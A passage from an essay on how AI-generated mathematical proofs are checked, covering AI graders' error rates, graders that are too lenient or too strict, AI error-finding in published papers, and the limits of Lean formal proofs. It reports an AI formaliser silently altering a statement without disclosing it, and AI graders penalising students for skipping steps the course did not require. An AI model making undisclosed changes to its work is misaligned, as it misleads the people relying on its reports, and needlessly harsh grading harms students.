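In a logic puzzle from *LogicGraph* (2026), one premise is that a system is controlled if it is operational and has dispensers. One solution derived "controlled" from "operational" and "dispensers" without citing this rule. A formal checker rejected the step, but the AI judges accepted it, apparently because they had supplied the rule themselves. The rejection seems harsh, since the rule was among the premises, but supplying a missing rule is more dangerous when the rule is false.

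*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a grader that sometimes treated a false claim as merely "missing justification" and gave partial credit to a proof whose whole method had failed. The grader was based on o3 and made the most errors on o3's proofs, misgrading 28.9 per cent of them, compared with 23.3 and 16.9 per cent of the proofs by two other models. A grader based on the same model that wrote a proof may treat the same false claims as true.

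*QEDBench* cites earlier findings that AI judges accepted more than 96 per cent of correct solutions but rejected fewer than 25 per cent of invalid ones. At those rates, if half the solutions were correct, about 44 per cent of the accepted ones would be invalid.

Other AI graders are too strict. QEDBench found that human experts accepted implicit steps in standard contour integrals in complex analysis, while AI graders penalised them. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants agreed on the quality of 87 per cent of solutions, but the graduates and an AI grader agreed on only 67 per cent. The AI often found real mistakes but graded them more harshly than the humans did, and it marked students down for skipping steps the course didn't require. Disagreements between the human graders often arose because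 one had missed an error.

Stricter instructions do not necessarily make a grader better. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tells its graders to reject any proof that applies a theorem without checking its hypotheses. This rule would catch some of the First Proof failures, but it would also reject many ordinary human proofs. The evaluation process in *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) reduced false positives from 7.1 to 4.9 per cent, but it rejected more correct proofs, and overall agreement did not improve. Combining graders involves the same trade-off. The study of cheap judges found that requiring a unanimous vote made acceptances more trustworthy but let fewer correct proofs through than a majority vote did.

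AI graders seem most useful for finding errors that a person then confirms. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged mistakes in five, all of them real, including one in a paper of his own. Liu reports that OSVerify examined 11 OpenAI preprints and found mistakes in all of them that OpenAI's own model had overlooked. Neither result shows how many errors the checkers missed.

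### Formal proof

A formal proof leaves no gap for a reader to fill, but someone must still confirm that the formal statement is the intended theorem. Xena gives the example of a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. The statement is false because 0 is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

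A mathematician who knows Lean would spot this mistake at once, but other statements depend on far more code. Xena reports that the statement of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and that nobody was known to have checked them all carefully. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026. Hadari and Koberda report that two Lean organisations certified within a day that the 17 million lines of code proved the standard statement.

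Someone must also run the code. When Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he needed temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Checking a proof this way still takes far less work than formalising a large proof by hand, as Hales and his colleagues did with the Kepler conjecture.

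Formal proof is the best of these checks for deciding whether a theorem is true, but it is less useful for judging a written proof, because whoever formalises the text has to fill its gaps. The philosopher Jeremy Avigad thinks that formalising a proof may go beyond translation, since it may involve filling gaps and correcting errors, according to Weatherall and Wolfson's *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026). An AI formaliser may make such changes without reporting them, as ChatGPT did with the polynomial. Bastounis and colleagues found a subtler mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest version in the Lean code requires five. They claim only that the code does not confirm this part of the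 paper, not that the paper is wrong.

Credit is easier to assign if the system under test writes the formal proof itself, without human help. No reader has supplied any of the steps, though some may come from Lean's library or automatic routines. If a different model formalises the text, that model may have done the hard part.

Even a correct formal proof may not satisfy a reader who wants to know why the theorem is true. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman says he believes results checked in Lean, but considers that belief basically an appeal to authority until he has studied the results himself. He draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes a proof as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists each claim until compelled to accept it. Lean can do much of the sceptic's checking, but a person who reads only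 the certificate does not learn how the prover answers the sceptic's objections.

In the forum thread, Tao suggests formalising only one intricate part of a paper, treating the lemmas it needs as assumptions, and justifying those lemmas in the usual way. Riehl likes this approach and would ask authors for formal versions of the most delicate arguments, which would shift more of the burden from readers to authors. For an AI-written proof, that would mean formalising the steps that the proof covers in one vague sentence. A person would still need to check the assumed lemmas, including whether the cited papers contain them.
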